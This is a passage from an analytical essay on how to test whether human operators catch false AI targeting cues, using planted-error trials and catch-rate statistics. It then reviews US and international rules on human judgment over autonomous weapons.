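| Vetoes the same number of cues at random | 0.29 | 20 | 45 |
| Vetoes every false alarm and nothing else | 0.34 | 80 | 0 |
| Approves one cue in 100 at random | 0.81 | 79 | 178 |

The careful operator and the one who vetoes at random get the same score. A flawless operator scores 0.34, well below the score of someone who refuses nearly everything without looking.

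Douer and Meyer can reply that the theoretical score describes a rational person, who would not veto at random. In their experiments, they also calculated how well person and machine together distinguished defective items from intact ones, which would expose random choices. But that calculation requires knowing which items were defective, and anyone with the equivalent information about targets can count catches and wrongful vetoes directly.

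The human share is still useful as a warning. If it is close to zero over thousands of real cues, the operator is changing almost nothing. An army can see this in its logs without knowing which cues were right, but it would need a different test to find out whether the operator is failing to check the cues or is correctly trusting a very good machine.

### Planting false cues

A direct test would plant known false cues among correct ones. The testers could start with the machine's archived cues, using those that investigators have since shown to be true or false. Operators would review them on their usual screens, at their usual pace and with their usual sources of information. The testers would then measure the shares of false and correct cues that the operators vetoed.

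The planted cues should come from the machine's actual mistakes. False alarms tend to be the non-targets that look most like targets, so an operator who easily rejects boxes placed on random cars could still approve most of the machine's real errors. The test should also include real targets that nobody should strike, such as a launcher beside a family, and count refusing to strike them as correct.

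A test should also use the same default as the veto being tested. For an override veto, a planted strike should count as approved if the operator has not stopped it when the time runs out. If the testers waited for an answer, they would be testing an approval veto instead.

To support a catch rate above 90% with 95% confidence, a test needs at least 29 false cues, and the operator must catch all of them. An operator with a catch rate of exactly 90% would have only a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of doing so. The number of cues needed rises quickly if the operator misses any or if the standard is higher.

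| Catch rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with none missed | With one missed | With two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The army has to choose the number of trials and the number of permitted misses in advance. If it kept adding trials until an operator passed, the 95% confidence would no longer hold.

A short test also fails many good operators. Someone with a true catch rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so failing doesn't prove that an operator's catch rate is below 90%. An army that wanted to avoid dismissing good operators would need a longer test.

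The calculation assumes that the 29 trials are independent and equally difficult. If all 29 cues mark tanker lorries in the same desert, a perfect score reveals little about how operators would handle cues that mark clinics in a city. One trial from each of 29 operators estimates the group's average catch rate, but a few people who approve everything could go unnoticed.

An operator who vetoes every cue would also catch 29 out of 29 wrong ones, so the test needs correct cues as well. The person with d′ = 1.5 must veto 41% of correct cues to catch 90% of wrong ones, while someone with d′ = 3 would veto about 4%. To show with 95% confidence that the wrongful veto rate is below 10%, an operator would have to approve all 29 of 29 correct cues.

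### When operators expect planted errors

Planting false cues makes the test much shorter. With the machine that gives 8 false alarms in 188 cues, an operator would review about 680 cues before seeing 29 false ones. At a minute each, that takes more than 11 hours. If the testers raise the share of false cues to 80 in 260, reaching 29 takes about an hour and a half.

But the larger share of false cues can also change the operator's behavior. Suppose operators know roughly how many false cues to expect, have a d′ of 1.5 and decide optimally at equal stakes. They would catch 58% of false cues in the shorter test and 9% in real operations. The test would overstate their catch rate sixfold, even if they were equally attentive in both.

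Attention may change too. People miss a larger share of things that rarely appear, as the radiology research found, and are less likely to overlook an unexpected object when they have a reason to watch for it. An operator who knows that the next hour contains planted errors will probably search harder than one on the fourth quiet night of a deployment. But nobody dies from a mistake in a test, which could make some operators less careful. None of the targeting experiments described earlier compared people who expected planted errors with people who did not, so the size of the difference is unknown.

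An army could measure how knowing about a test affects operators' vetoes by telling only some operators about the planted cues, or by planting a few during routine shifts without announcing when. It could also use the veto rates for true and false cues to calculate d′, a measure of how well operators tell the two apart, and then estimate how many false cues they would catch if false cues were as common as in real use. This corrects for the different share of false cues in the test if operators adjust their criterion for vetoing as the model predicts, but the evidence suggests that they adjust too little. It doesn't correct for operators searching harder during the test.

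Airports already insert artificial threats into routine X-ray screening, though the screener's task is to find these threats rather than to reject false cues. Planting false cues in live targeting would be more dangerous, and the system would need a reliable block to stop an approved one from reaching a weapon. A missile-defence crew might also dismiss a real attack as a test, so simulation is safer for them.

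Permanent planting could also make operators suspicious of every cue. They would then stop a few more wrongful strikes but refuse more real targets, as in the earlier calculation for the improved machine.

### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

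The 2023 revision did not supply one. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, said that the core of the directive remained unchanged. The revision did add senior-level reviews. The policy also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon begins to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI policies. An operator with a working stop button could still fail to recognise when to press it.

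The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing targets to an operator and timing a shot, so it covers a sight such as SMASH. Some critics argue that the directive omits decision-support systems, but this is only partly right. Software that recommends a target to an analyst is not obviously either kind of weapon system, and Maven is harder to place than SMASH because it supplies targets to many weapons and is not part of any one of them. If the directive does not cover Maven, its tests could cover the missile but not the software and the human check that selected its target.

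NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticizes the directive more broadly for not covering the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. The criticism about use seems overstated. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification studies and was then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the revision was partly meant to bring in the department's AI policies, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The criticism about testing is stronger, because a general duty to test a weapon does not specify how many false cues to plant.

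The directive may have changed since. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update and a review every year. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. The 90-day deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. The chain-of-command requirement concerns who has authority over a system, but an operator with full authority to refuse a strike can still catch none of the system's errors.

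### A Senate proposal that could produce the data

Congress may add more detailed requirements. In the draft defence bill it finished in June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to explain it. Systems would have to allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep lethal force under human authority.

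The draft applies to military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it may cover decision-support software that the directive omits. It would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the repository included every false alarm that an operator vetoed or that led to a strike, analysts could estimate a catch rate from it. They would also need records of the correct cues that operators refused, but those refusals may never look like incidents. The estimate would still leave out wrongful strikes that the military never acknowledged.

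The bill sets criteria for testing systems but, as the Arms Control Association describes it, does not set a minimum rate at which human supervisors must catch errors. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

An earlier law, summarised by AGORA as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, covers notification when the Pentagon waives the directive. Those notifications could show how often officials make exceptions, but an operator can still approve every cue in a system that follows every procedure.

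### International rules on automation bias

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The United States launched it, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and are less prone to automation bias.

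This comes closer to the problem than the directive's wording does, because it accounts for the risk that a person with the power to refuse may not use it well. But the declaration is not legally binding, and a state could satisfy its training provision with a one-hour lecture. It does not require the state to check whether attendees reject more wrong cues afterwards. The experiments on remedies found that a warning may only make people more suspicious of every cue.

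A UN expert group has also included measures against automation bias in its draft text on autonomous weapons. Like the declaration, the draft sets no limit on such bias. A state could report that it had taken these measures without reporting how often its operators approved false alarms.

On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states took part and that nearly 100 had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban. The agreement fell well short of that, and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a diplomat said military powers had imposed many obstacles.

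The new instrument might not apply to most of the vetoes discussed here, because the talks concern weapons with little or no human oversight, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). An analyst who approves each of Maven's targets formally provides oversight, even with 3.6 seconds per target. Unless the drafters define oversight by what it achieves, a state could exempt a system from the rules by adding a person who approves everything.

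None of these texts sets a measurable standard for the human check, such as a catch rate, a maximum wrongful veto rate, a minimum time per cue or a number of test trials.

### The case for leaving judgment to commanders

There are good reasons not to write a single catch rate into a rule. The US government has long argued that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the situation. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles may reasonably accept a low catch rate, because rejecting a correct cue could lose the ship. A team choosing buildings to bomb in a city usually has more time, and its mistakes can kill people who pose no threat.

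A fixed catch rate could also penalise a better machine, because a rational operator should catch a smaller share of that machine's false alarms. If a rule required a 90% catch rate for every machine, the operator with d′ = 1.5 would have to refuse 41% of the correct cues even from the improved machine. An army might meet the standard by refusing many lawful targets, or by planting errors in the test that are easy to spot.

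Some vetoes also depend on judgments that a test can't score as right or wrong. Two careful commanders might disagree about whether destroying a launcher justifies the expected harm to people nearby. Testers can plant a clinic mislabelled as a headquarters and know the right answer, but many proportionality decisions have no agreed answer.

These are strong arguments against a universal pass mark, but weak arguments against measuring operators' performance. A commander deciding whether a 15-second check is adequate for a particular city needs to know how many false cues operators catch in that time and how many correct ones they reject. Without those figures, even a commander with good judgment about targets can only guess whether the check is adequate.

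A rule could therefore require planted-error tests for each combination of machine, task and time limit, and let the commander set the acceptable rates. The commander would have to record those rates before the operation, and how much worse they judge a wrongful strike to be than a wrongful veto. Investigators could then compare what the operators did with what the commander had accepted. The army would have to repeat the tests when the software or the setting changed, which would take time and trained staff. It would have good reason to keep the results secret, since an enemy could use them to design decoys, but it could still show them to independent inspectors.
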